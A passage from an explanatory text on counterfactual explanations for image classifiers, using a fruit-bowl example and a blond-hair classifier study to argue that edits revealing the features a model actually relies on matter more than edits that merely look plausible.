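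The same applies to the fruit bowl. If the model gets "yellow" mostly from the bowl, as in the earlier example with one layer, a human annotator will still mark the bananas. Removing them leaves the answer unchanged, so the relative learns to distrust the answer but doesn't learn that it came from the bowl. Removing only the bowl would expose the cause, but the relative may dismiss the result as a glitch because people don't expect a bowl to affect the colour of bananas.

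Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-looking edit that correctly reveals the features a classifier used is more valuable than a beautiful one that does not. In their tests, a classifier for blond hair changed its decision when the hair became darker, but also when the face became more masculine. A developer needs to see the second edit because it looks wrong as an explanation of hair colour.

A program could show both the edit that removes the region people would expect to matter and the edit that affects the answer most. It would find the second by testing the model rather than by reading its attention. If removing the bananas leaves the answer unchanged but removing the bowl changes it, the relative has a reason to check the fruit, and the developer knows where to start looking.
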